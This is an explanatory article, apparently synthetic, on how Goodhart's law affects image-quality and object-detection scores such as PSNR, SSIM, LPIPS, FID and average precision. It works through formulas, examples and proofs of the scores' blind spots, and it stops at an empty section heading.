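# Goodhart's law in computer vision: why image-quality and detection scores can mislead

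## How vision systems are scored, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measurable stand-in for some quality tends to lose its link with that quality once people select for the stand-in or optimise it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. The law matters for computer vision, where researchers build systems that generate, repair and interpret images, because the field ranks its systems largely by automatic scores. Some scores measure the quality of pictures, and others measure how well detectors find objects in a picture and draw a box around each one.

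The target is the quality one cares about, and the proxy is the measurable quantity used in its place. If a company wants an image generator whose pictures look real to people, that realism is the target. After each training run, its engineers compute a proxy, the distance between statistics of the generated pictures and statistics of real photographs. A hospital that wants a detector for mammograms cares about missed cancers and healthy women called back unnecessarily. The developers measure how well the detector's boxes overlap the ground truth, which is the set of boxes radiologists drew on stored scans. This overlap is also a proxy, since a detector could match the radiologists' boxes closely on old scans and still do little for patients.

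Developers use proxies because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) gathered about 484,000 human judgements of image similarity through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judgement took roughly three seconds, or some 400 hours in total for a single dataset of small image patches. A laboratory that wants to evaluate its generator several times a day cannot buy that much labour each time. An automatic score costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result on the same files every time, and lets readers compare systems across papers. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook that students wrote in a university seminar, adds that shared benchmarks allow a comparison with a human baseline. These are good reasons to use automatic scores, and they also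 explain why so much selection and training pressure falls on a handful of formulas.

### Scores for images

Where an original exists, as it does in compression, noise removal or super-resolution (making a larger, sharper image from a small one), researchers can compare the output with the original directly. Scores of this kind are full-reference scores. The oldest in common use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR:

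$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels, and MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value is meant to indicate better quality. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 10 levels gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of about 28.1 decibels. Raising a random half of the pixels by 10 and lowering the other half by 10 makes the photograph grainy but gives the same PSNR. The formula treats each pixel independently, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason such measures suit images badly. Their example is blur, which changes an image's appearance a great deal but its squared error only a little.

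The structural similarity index, SSIM, looks at neighbourhoods instead of single pixels. A small window slides over both images, and at each position the formula compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean inside the window, σ² is the variance, σ<sub>xy</sub> is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. In the example above, SSIM would give the two damaged photographs different scores, because grain disturbs the local pattern and uniform brightening does not.

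Learned perceptual image patch similarity, LPIPS, is the score that Zhang and colleagues built from their human judgements. It relies on a feature extractor, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Both images go through a network that has learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The evaluator reads out the activations at several layers; for the network VGG16 these are five convolutional layers, as *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on spotting generated images, sets out. Learned weights then scale each channel, and the squared differences go into an average over positions and a sum over layers. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula in vector form. Written out channel by channel, it is

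$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_{l} \operatorname*{mean}_{i,j} \left[ \sum_{c} \omega_{l,c}^2 \left(a_{l,c,i,j} - b_{l,c,i,j}\right)^2 \right]$$

where a and b are the features of the two images x and y, l is the layer, c the channel, i and j the position within the layer, and ω the learned channel weight. Lower means more alike.

The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant an original patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer. The distortions included noise, compression, artefacts from neural networks, and the real outputs of algorithms for super-resolution, deblurring and colouring. Deep features agreed with the participants far better than PSNR or SSIM did, even when the network had learned without human labels, though a network with random weights did much worse. The team worried that participants could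 choose which kind of similarity to attend to, so they ran a second test in which two patches appeared for one second each and the participant said whether they were the same. Because people judged small patches quickly in these tests, anyone who applies LPIPS to full-size pictures is assuming that the agreement carries over.

An image generator has no original to match. One can still judge a single picture without an original, with a no-reference score, but the most common practice is to compare whole collections. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, for this purpose. The evaluator passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, and records the features. Each set then shrinks to two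 summaries: the mean of its features (μ) and their covariance (Σ), which describes how the features spread and vary together. FID is the distance between the two summaries:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_g) - 2\,\text{Tr}\left[(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right]$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is nominally better. With a single feature, the covariance is the square of the standard deviation, so the three Tr terms together reduce to (σ<sub>r</sub> − σ<sub>g</sub>)². If the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated feature has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the means contribute 0.5² = 0.25. The spreads contribute 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the FID is 0.29.

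A generator with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5 also scores 0.29 (0.04 + 0.25). Its average output is closer to the real average, but its outputs are much less varied, so the two generators get the same score for different failures. FID also depends only on the mean and covariance of the features, and this limit has provable consequences.

The older Inception Score rewards a generator when the classifier assigns each picture confidently to one class while the pictures as a whole cover many classes. As a formula it is

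$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right)$$

where p(y|x) is the classifier's distribution over classes for one picture, p(y) the average of those distributions over all pictures, and KL a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Higher is nominally better. Heusel and colleagues accepted that the Inception Score correlates with human judgement, and their complaint was that no real image enters the calculation. FID was their repair.

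### Scores for detectors

A detector returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence. Evaluators usually judge whether a box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Take a true box of 10 by 10 pixels and a predicted box of the same size that is 2 pixels too far to the right. They share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 4 pixels off, the IoU falls to 60/140, or 0.43. With the common threshold of 0.5, only the first prediction counts as correct.

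Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, lay out the steps that follow. Each true object can match only one detection. If several boxes overlap it enough, the one with the highest confidence takes the match and the others count as false positives, along with every box that overlaps nothing. True objects without a match are false negatives. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found:

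$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Precision and recall both depend on the operating point, the confidence threshold below which the user discards detections. Raising the threshold tends to increase precision and reduce recall. Average precision (AP) avoids the need to choose a single threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves from high to low.

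In a simple example, a test set has four true objects of one class, and a detector returns four boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are a hit, a hit, a miss (a box with no matching object) and a hit.

| Detections kept | Latest result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | hit | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | miss | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | hit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

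Recall rises by a quarter at each hit, so AP is the sum of the precision values at each hit divided by the number of true objects: (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.6875. The fourth object adds nothing because the detector never found it.

AP depends on the order of the detections as well as the number of hits. Had the miss come second, the precisions at the three hits would have been 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and AP would have dropped to about 0.604. Many evaluators would report 0.625 for that second ordering because they first interpolate the curve, replacing each precision with the highest precision found at that recall or any greater one. Interpolation leaves the AP of the first ordering unchanged. The evaluation for COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, averages precision at 101 evenly spaced recall values instead of measuring the exact area under the curve, which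 changes the first ordering's AP from 0.6875 to about 0.691. That difference is small, but Oksuz and colleagues warn that such differences grow for classes with few examples. In LVIS, a dataset with around a thousand classes, the median class had only nine instances in the subset of 5,000 images that its creators analysed.

Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision, mAP. The COCO evaluation also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, to give some credit for accurate boxes. The box above that was 2 pixels off, with an IoU of 0.67, counts as a hit at the first four thresholds and a miss at the other six. The final score combines false alarms, missed objects and inaccurate boxes across every class and confidence threshold, so very different detectors can have the same score. A detector in use runs at one operating point, and AP doesn't help in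 choosing it.

### Goodhart's remark and the four mechanisms

Goodhart was writing about central banks that tried to steer an economy through quantities such as the money supply. He claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control the outcome. The best-known version came later, from the study of audit. Hoskin wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took this up in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the inspection of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is easy to misread because by "target" she means a number that people aim at, which in the vocabulary of proxy and target would be a proxy under optimisation.

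*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that cause the failure the slogan describes. In the paper's setting, someone wants a high value of a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so keeps whatever has an M above some cut-off. In vision, G is the quality of a system and M is its score.

In the regressional mechanism, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Choosing the system with the highest M selects for both quality and lucky noise, so the winner's quality is usually lower than its score. If quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, a system that scores two units above average is expected to be only one unit above average in quality. When a laboratory trains fifty copies of a generator from different random starts and publishes the copy with the lowest FID, that low score is partly due to luck.

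Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is often harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as apparently the easiest of the four to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to work out how far to discount a high score. The top scorer is still the best choice, though one should expect less of it than its score suggests. Whether this holds depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G + ξ, with different distributions for the error ξ. The law is very weak when the errors follow a bell curve. But if large errors are common enough (specifically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal), M and G correlate negatively among the top scorers, so choosing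 a still higher score tends to mean choosing something worse. Intuitively, this is because the highest scores are mostly the result of huge errors. Finding out which case a given vision score resembles requires measuring its errors.

In the extremal mechanism, a relationship holds in the range where people observed it, but optimisation pushes the system out of that range. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind-speed instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. In vision, the equivalent would be a quality network that is fitted to photographs with ordinary defects and then used to optimise images until they are unlike any photograph, at which point a high score no longer indicates quality. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal case to extrapolation and the regressional case to interpolation, and it considers the extremal case harder to foresee because the behaviour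 changes sharply as optimisation increases.

Causal failures happen when someone acts directly on the proxy. Two quantities can move together because they share a cause, or because one leads to the other through an intermediate step, and intervening in the wrong place raises one without changing the other. The plainest example in Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who changes the grades, which doesn't improve learning. Sharp photographs tend to be good because careful photographers produce both qualities, but applying a sharpening filter to a bad photograph raises its measured sharpness and doesn't make it good.

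The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward. A team that cares more about first place on a leaderboard than about making a useful detector can add boxes with very low confidence to every image, since boxes at the bottom of the ranking may raise AP but cannot lower it.

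Real cases rarely fit just one category. A generator trained against a score may exploit noise in that score and also leave the range in which anyone checked it, and the research team may have its own reasons not to examine the results closely. The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. Statistical methods can correct for a winner's luck, but not for a proxy that has stopped tracking the goal.

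### Three different troubles with a score

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for cases where optimisation *causes* the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. Their regressional category fits this definition awkwardly, since mild noise weakens the relationship at the highest proxy values but does not collapse it. Citing the law whenever a score misleads, as people often do, is too loose, because a score can also mislead for two reasons that don't require optimisation.

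A score may omit part of the target. PSNR gives the brightened photograph and the grainy one the same 28.1 decibels. AP at a threshold of 0.5 gives a box that barely qualifies the same credit as a perfect one. Faults like these exist even if nobody has tuned a system to the score, so researchers can find them by reading the formula or by testing it on images that no one has optimised.

People may also use a score outside the conditions in which it was checked. The human evidence behind LPIPS comes from quick judgements of small patches. FID uses features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, so a researcher who computes it on chest X-rays is relying on features that weren't chosen for X-rays. FID might work well there, but nobody knows until someone compares it with radiologists' judgement. This resembles the extremal mechanism, except that in the extremal case the optimiser, rather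 than a person applying the score to new material, causes the mismatch.

The remaining problem is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, where a score tracks its target reasonably well until people select or train systems on it. Vision researchers often do both. When Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments, other researchers were already using distances between VGG features as a training objective, called perceptual loss. Researchers now also train systems against networks that have learned from human choices to predict which image people prefer. Selection is a milder form of the same pressure, and it occurs whenever a team keeps the variant with the best score and drops the rest, even if nobody trains on that score.

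Not every benchmark failure is an example of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, a claim many researchers reject. In support, it lists several failures of language-model benchmarks and attributes them all to Goodhart's law. The law does cover one of them, selective reporting, in which some companies privately tested many model variants on a public leaderboard and published only the best. Another example is different. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests are faulty whether or not anyone has optimised for them, and the remedy is to repair them.

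Training a system to improve a score can worsen anything the score omits, so a small omission that did no harm among ordinary systems can matter a great deal after training. Telling whether a score was a poor proxy from the start or became one through optimisation therefore requires a comparison over time and at least one other measure, such as human ratings or a held-out score (one not used to train or select the system). Suppose FID ranks twenty existing generators in the same order as human raters do, and a team then trains a new generator to lower its FID. If the FID falls but the raters like the pictures less than before, that would be evidence of Goodhart's law. If the two rankings had differed before training, the same result would show only that FID had always been a poor proxy.

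## What can be proved about the scores

Some weaknesses of a score can be proved from its formula alone. There are such proofs for FID, for PSNR and other full-reference scores, for AP, and for the general practice of picking whatever scores highest. They all rest on assumptions, and a simple example with one pixel or a few bounding boxes usually shows where those assumptions matter.

### Different features with an FID of zero

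FID uses only the mean and covariance of the features, so it is zero for any two sources of images that agree on both, even if they differ in other ways. Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for any distribution of features that varies at all and has finite variance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. The result concerns FID's population value, the value one would get from an unlimited number of images.

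If the real features do not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the proof uses the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the second distribution. If they are already normal, the proof replaces the variation along each main axis with a coin toss that lands one standard deviation above or below the mean. For a single standard normal feature, this gives a variable that is −1 or +1 with equal chance. Its mean is 0, and its variance is 1 because its square is always 1. The standard normal has the same mean and variance, so the FID between the two is zero. Yet about 38% of normal draws fall between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that contains none of the coin-toss values.

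The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the usual alternative to FID, is stricter but still misses some differences. It compares features through a polynomial of degree three, so its population value is zero whenever two distributions have the same averages for all products of up to three features. The coin and the bell curve meet this condition because they have the same mean and variance and are both symmetric around zero. They first differ at the fourth power, which averages 1 for the coin and 3 for the bell curve.

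Chen also tried the construction on features of real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. An artificial two-peaked distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real features had an FID of 2.00 at 25,000 samples, compared with 1.99 for a second batch of real features. In a harsher version, Chen adjusted 2,500 artificial feature vectors until their sample mean and covariance equalled those of the reference batch. Their FID was 0.003, a far better score than the 19.5 for real features that Chen had held back.

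Chen credits earlier papers with finding examples of this blind spot and presents the proposition as a general statement of it. The proposition is about lists of numbers and doesn't guarantee that any picture produces the features in question. Showing that such pictures exist requires separate evidence, and Chen supplied some by optimising noise images until they scored better than real photographs on FID.

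### FID depends on the number of images

The 19.5 for real features looks odd, because the FID between two batches from the same source ought to be zero. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain the gap. When an evaluator computes FID from N generated images, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FID}_N] = \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N} + O\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\right)$$

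where FID<sub>∞</sub> is the population value and K depends on the generator. The last term stands for corrections that shrink much faster than K/N.

Suppose there is one feature, whose real mean is known to be 0, and a perfect generator whose feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 100 generated images, the sample mean will typically miss 0 by about 0.1. FID includes the square of this error, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel, and they add 1/100 = 0.01 to the score on average. With 10,000 images they add 0.0001. The covariance is a bigger problem, because Inception-v3 gives 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries that the evaluator must estimate from the same few thousand images. Chong and Forsyth's derivation covers any smooth formula that takes averages over independent samples as its input.

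Chen's figures fit the formula closely. The FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 images was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. Multiplying each FID by its sample size gives 48,600 and 49,750, so K is nearly constant and the population value is close to zero, as it should be. An FID of 24 can therefore result entirely from using too few images.

Chong and Forsyth found that K varies a good deal between generators, so agreeing on a sample size does not make comparisons safe. For example, generator A could have a population value of 10 and a K of 30,000, and generator B a population value of 10.5 and a K of 20,000. At 10,000 images, A scores 13.0 and B scores 12.5, so B appears better. At 50,000 images, A scores 10.6 and B scores 10.9, so A appears better. Chong and Forsyth observed such a reversal between two copies of DCGAN, an early image generator, that differed only in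 their training runs.

Repeating the evaluation does not expose the bias, because every run shares it. Over 50 runs at 50,000 images, the FID of the face generator StyleGAN averaged 4.33 with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Chong and Forsyth compute FID at several sample sizes, fit a straight line to the scores against 1/N, and take the line's value where 1/N is zero. They prove a similar bias for the Inception Score, which comes out too low in small samples, so a small sample makes a generator look worse on both scores.

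The bias can reverse a ranking only if the difference in K/N is larger than the real gap between the generators, so Chong and Forsyth go further than their evidence when they conclude that no comparison at a finite sample size is reliable. A K of around 49,000, as in Chen's data, adds about one point at 50,000 images, so a lead of ten points at that size is probably safe and a lead of half a point is not. The sample sizes also have to match, because some researchers use 10,000 images and others 50,000, and the same generator will look better with 50,000.

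Sampling error can also make a slight loss of variety look like an improvement. Chen compared two batches of 2,500 real features after shrinking every deviation from the mean in one batch by 10%. The average FID fell only slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. In the FID formula, scaling the deviations by a factor c multiplies the term Tr(Σ<sub>g</sub>) by c² and the cross term Tr((Σ<sub>r</sub>Σ<sub>g</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>) by c. With perfect estimates of two equal covariances, FID is lowest at c = 1. Noise in the estimates makes the cross term too small, which moves the lowest FID to a value of c below 1.

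This is measurement error, and it occurs even if nobody optimises FID. But it also gives careless or ambitious teams some room for selection, because they can choose N.

### Accuracy against realism in restored images

A restoration algorithm has to fill in what damage removed from an image. PSNR scores the result by its squared error against the original. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove that when the damage has destroyed information, reducing the error beyond some point makes the results look less natural.

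Suppose a pixel was −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the damaged image gives no hint as to which. If the algorithm fills in the value g, the expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(g-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(g+1)^2 = 1 + g^2$$

The best guess is therefore 0, with an error of 1, even though 0 never occurs in an original. Realistic output would have to be −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Since the algorithm has no information about which value is correct, it can do no better than pick one at random. Half of its guesses then have an error of 0 and the other half an error of 4, so the average error is 2.

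When an algorithm enlarges a small picture of a house, it may be unable to tell exactly where the roof ends, so any crisp edge it draws will probably be a little out of place. Averaging all the possible edges gives the lowest expected squared error, but the average of many crisp edges in slightly different positions is a gradual ramp from dark to light, which people see as blur. An algorithm trained for PSNR will therefore blur whatever it cannot recover, and one that draws a convincing sharp edge will score lower. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 10 log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 3 decibels.

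Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism never has to increase the squared error by more than those 3 decibels. The algorithm can pick at random among the possible originals, weighting each by its probability given the damaged image. The picked image and the true original are then two independent draws from the same distribution. Their expected squared difference is twice the variance, and the variance is the smallest error that any algorithm can achieve. The lost pixel is a worst case, where the error doubles. In other settings, such as a normally distributed signal with added noise, the increase can be much smaller.

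*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula from earlier work for the whole range between the two extremes:

$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\right)^2$$

D is the lowest possible squared error when the restored images lie at distance P from real ones. P is the Wasserstein-2 distance, roughly how far the outputs would have to move to match the distribution of the originals. D* is the smallest error overall, and P* is the distance of the algorithm that achieves it. For the lost pixel, both are 1. An algorithm that tosses a coin and outputs −0.5 or +0.5 has a distance of 0.5 and an error of 1.25. Halving the distance therefore adds 0.25 to the error, and reducing it from there to zero adds another 0.75. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) describes methods that let a user choose a point on this range after training, such as blending an accurate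 reconstruction with a realistic one.

The general theorem covers any measure of difference from the original, which Blau and Michaeli call distortion, and nearly any distance between the distribution of restored images and that of natural ones, which is their definition of perceptual quality. The definition has a link to experiments in which people guess whether an image is real. If an ideal judge makes the guess, the chance of success is

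$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}$$

where d<sub>TV</sub> is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without any overlap. The judge always catches the algorithm that fills in 0, and does no better than chance against the one that tosses a coin.

Replacing squared error with another measure does not reliably remove the conflict. One alternative counts only whether the guess is exactly right, so averaging brings no benefit. Blau and Michaeli consider an original that can be −1, 0 or +1, with added noise of standard deviation 1. If −1 and +1 each have probability 0.4 and 0 has probability 0.2, the most probable original is always −1 or +1, so the algorithm never outputs 0, though a fifth of the originals are 0. Each output is plausible on its own, but the outputs as a whole have the wrong distribution. Blau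 and Michaeli prove that for any measure with a unique best algorithm, even if that algorithm is perfectly realistic on one problem, an arbitrarily small change to the problem can make the best algorithm unrealistic. If several algorithms tie for best, at least one of them is unrealistic.

This applies to LPIPS and other distances between network features as well as to PSNR. Blau and Michaeli found, however, that the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture an image's content. A laboratory may therefore gain something by switching from PSNR to LPIPS, but it cannot rely on a full-reference score to measure realism at every level of performance.

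The theorem also explains how the relationship between PSNR and visual quality can change over time, an example of the extremal mechanism of Goodhart's law. An algorithm far from the limit can improve in both accuracy and realism, so PSNR and visual quality may rise together for years. Near the limit, an algorithm can improve one only by worsening the other, and the correlation becomes negative, as Blau and Michaeli saw among 16 super-resolution algorithms.

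PSNR, which is computed from squared error, is still a sensible proxy when the goal is accuracy. Perceptual quality in the theorem concerns only how natural the outputs look as a collection, so an algorithm that ignored its input and returned random photographs would have perfect perceptual quality. The realistic guess for the lost pixel is also wrong half the time, and a doctor reading a scan may well prefer a grey pixel to an invented detail. Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting a full-reference score and a no-reference score together, because neither can replace the other.

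### What AP leaves out

AP uses each detection's confidence only to rank the boxes. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) point out in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that dividing every confidence by 100 leaves the score unchanged. A detector that reports 90% confidence and is right half the time can have the same AP as one whose confidences are accurate.

The order also explains why adding boxes at the bottom of the list never lowers AP. AP adds up the precision at each hit, and a box ranked below all others cannot affect the precision at earlier hits. If the new box is a hit, it adds a positive amount, and if it is a miss, it adds nothing. This holds at every IoU threshold, so it also holds for the COCO average over ten thresholds. The new boxes must rank below all the existing ones, since a wrong box higher up reduces the precision at every later hit.

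In the earlier example, a detector returned two hits, a miss and a hit, in that order, for four true objects, and its AP was 0.6875. Suppose it adds 100 wild guesses with very low confidence, and the fiftieth happens to hit the fourth object. That hit is number 54 in the list, where precision is 4/54, or 0.074. AP rises by a quarter of this, to about 0.706.

| | Original list | With 100 guesses added |
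|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False detections | 1 | 100 |
| Precision over the whole list | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| AP | 0.6875 | 0.706 |

Benchmarks limit this by capping the number of detections. COCO counts at most 100 per image, according to Oksuz and colleagues. If all four objects were in one image, the cap would remove the last four guesses but not the lucky hit, so AP would still be 0.706.

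Conversely, raising the confidence threshold removes boxes from the bottom of the list, which can lower AP but never raise it. A team therefore maximizes AP by submitting every box, including those no user would want to see. How much real detectors gain from this has to be measured in experiments.

Oksuz and colleagues propose another score, the LRP error, that removes the incentive. If every correct box fits perfectly, the LRP error at a given threshold is the number of false detections and missed objects divided by the number of hits, false detections and missed objects. Loose boxes add a penalty. The optimal LRP error is the lowest value over all thresholds. With perfectly fitting boxes, the original list in the example gives (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Adding the 100 guesses leaves it at 0.4, because the best threshold discards them.

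Very different detectors can also share one AP. Oksuz and colleagues drew up three imaginary detectors, each with an AP of 0.5. One finds half the objects and makes no mistakes. Another finds every object but returns a false near-duplicate for each, and a third lies in between. The rankings in this table fit those descriptions, for an image with four objects:

| Detector | Boxes in order of confidence | Objects found | False detections | AP |
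|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | hit, hit | 2 | 0 | (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 |
| In between | hit, miss, miss, hit, miss, hit | 3 | 3 | (1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5 |
| Duplicating | miss, hit, miss, hit, miss, hit, miss, hit | 4 | 4 | (½ + ½ + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5 |

A program that starts tracking an object as soon as it has a detection needs few false alarms, so the cautious detector would suit it. The duplicating detector would be the obvious choice for a rescue drone that searches the sea for swimmers. The optimal LRP error does not separate the two detectors either, since it is 0.5 for both when the boxes fit perfectly. They differ only in the components that Oksuz and colleagues also report, one for false detections and one for missed objects. Any single number that merges the two kinds of error will give some detectors the same score even though their errors differ, so a buyer also needs to know which kind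 a detector makes.

### Picking the highest score

The remaining results concern selection itself and apply to any score. In the model from the previous section, a score M is the sum of the target G and an error ξ. Suppose that target and error are independent, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. The expected quality of a system with score m is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, m$$

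The fraction is the target's variance divided by the score's variance. If the error has half the standard deviation of the target, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a system that scores 3 units above average is on average 2.4 units better. However strict the selection, each additional unit of score adds 0.8 units of quality on average.

That reassuring result depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that systems' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that the score is exact except for a software fault that adds 100 points to the scores of a random 1% of systems.

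| Systems kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All | 5.0 |
| Score of 9 or more | 9.1 |
| Score of 9.9 or more | 7.5 |
| Any cut-off between 10 and 100 | 5.0 |

Moderate selection works well. Stricter selection discards more of the good systems but keeps every system with a faulty score, and above a score of 10 only those systems remain. Because the fault occurs at random, they are of average quality.

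The software fault is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, in which huge values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the error is independent of quality and so heavy-tailed that when two errors have an enormous sum, one of them almost always makes up nearly all of it. If quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, the expected quality of the selected systems approaches the overall average as the cut-off rises. If the error instead has a very light tail, as a bell curve does, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without bound.

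*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Their calculations show that correlation alone is a poor guide to which form to expect. The size and frequency of the largest errors matter more. When a score correlates with the target at 0.99 across all systems and its errors follow a bell curve, their rough criterion allows selection as strict as one system in 50 billion before the correlation among the selected systems fades. If quality is bounded and the errors follow a power law, they advise against keeping fewer than about 14% of the candidates at the same correlation, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A vision researcher who reports only that a score correlates well with human ratings has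 therefore not shown that the top-scoring system is a good choice.

If the error is independent of quality, extreme selection at worst yields the same expected quality as not selecting at all. The outcome can be worse if the errors are largest where quality is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail grows thicker as quality drops. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Something similar is conceivable in vision, because a network that rates images may well make its largest errors on images unlike any in its training data, and many of those images look terrible. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

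Training optimizes a score harder than selection does, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. A generator that returns one overrated picture in every thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has hardly changed. But if that picture's reward is 10,000 points too high, the average reward rises by about 10 while the pictures get no better. When the errors are light-tailed and independent, the penalty works, and gradually relaxing it keeps improving the pictures' real quality.

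Kwa and colleagues then checked two reward models for language and found that the rewards looked light-tailed on text written by another language model. They also think that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, so neither their warning nor their reassurance applies directly. Their measurements don't cover image scores, whose errors need to be checked separately.

### How far the proofs reach

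Some of these results hold for every system. The bias affects any FID computed from a finite number of images, and adding low-ranked boxes never lowers any detector's score. The matched-moment result is weaker, because it guarantees only that bad features with a perfect FID exist. If a generator never produces such features unless someone trains it to, this flaw would do no harm in ordinary comparisons. Similarly, the conflict between accuracy and realism matters little for a restoration algorithm that is still poor at both, and heavy-tailed errors are a danger only for scores that have them. Researchers need experiments on images and detectors, not just algebra, to determine which of these conditions a real system meets.

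## Experiments that alter images and watch the score

A researcher can test a score by altering a set of images in a known way and computing the score before and after. If the change makes the images worse, the score should get worse too, and it should worsen further as the damage increases. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another score for generated images, states this as a formal requirement and tests it with increasing levels of noise, blur, resolution loss, JPEG compression and colour shifts. A change that people can hardly see should not move the score by more than the gap between two competing generators' scores.

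Nobody trains or selects a system on the score in these experiments, so a score that fails one is not an example of Goodhart's law. The failure shows that the score omits part of the target, or that people use it outside the conditions in which it works. One distortion that moves the score in the wrong direction is enough to show this. Passing is weaker evidence, because a score that responds correctly to blur and noise may still fail on another distortion.

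### Resizing and compression

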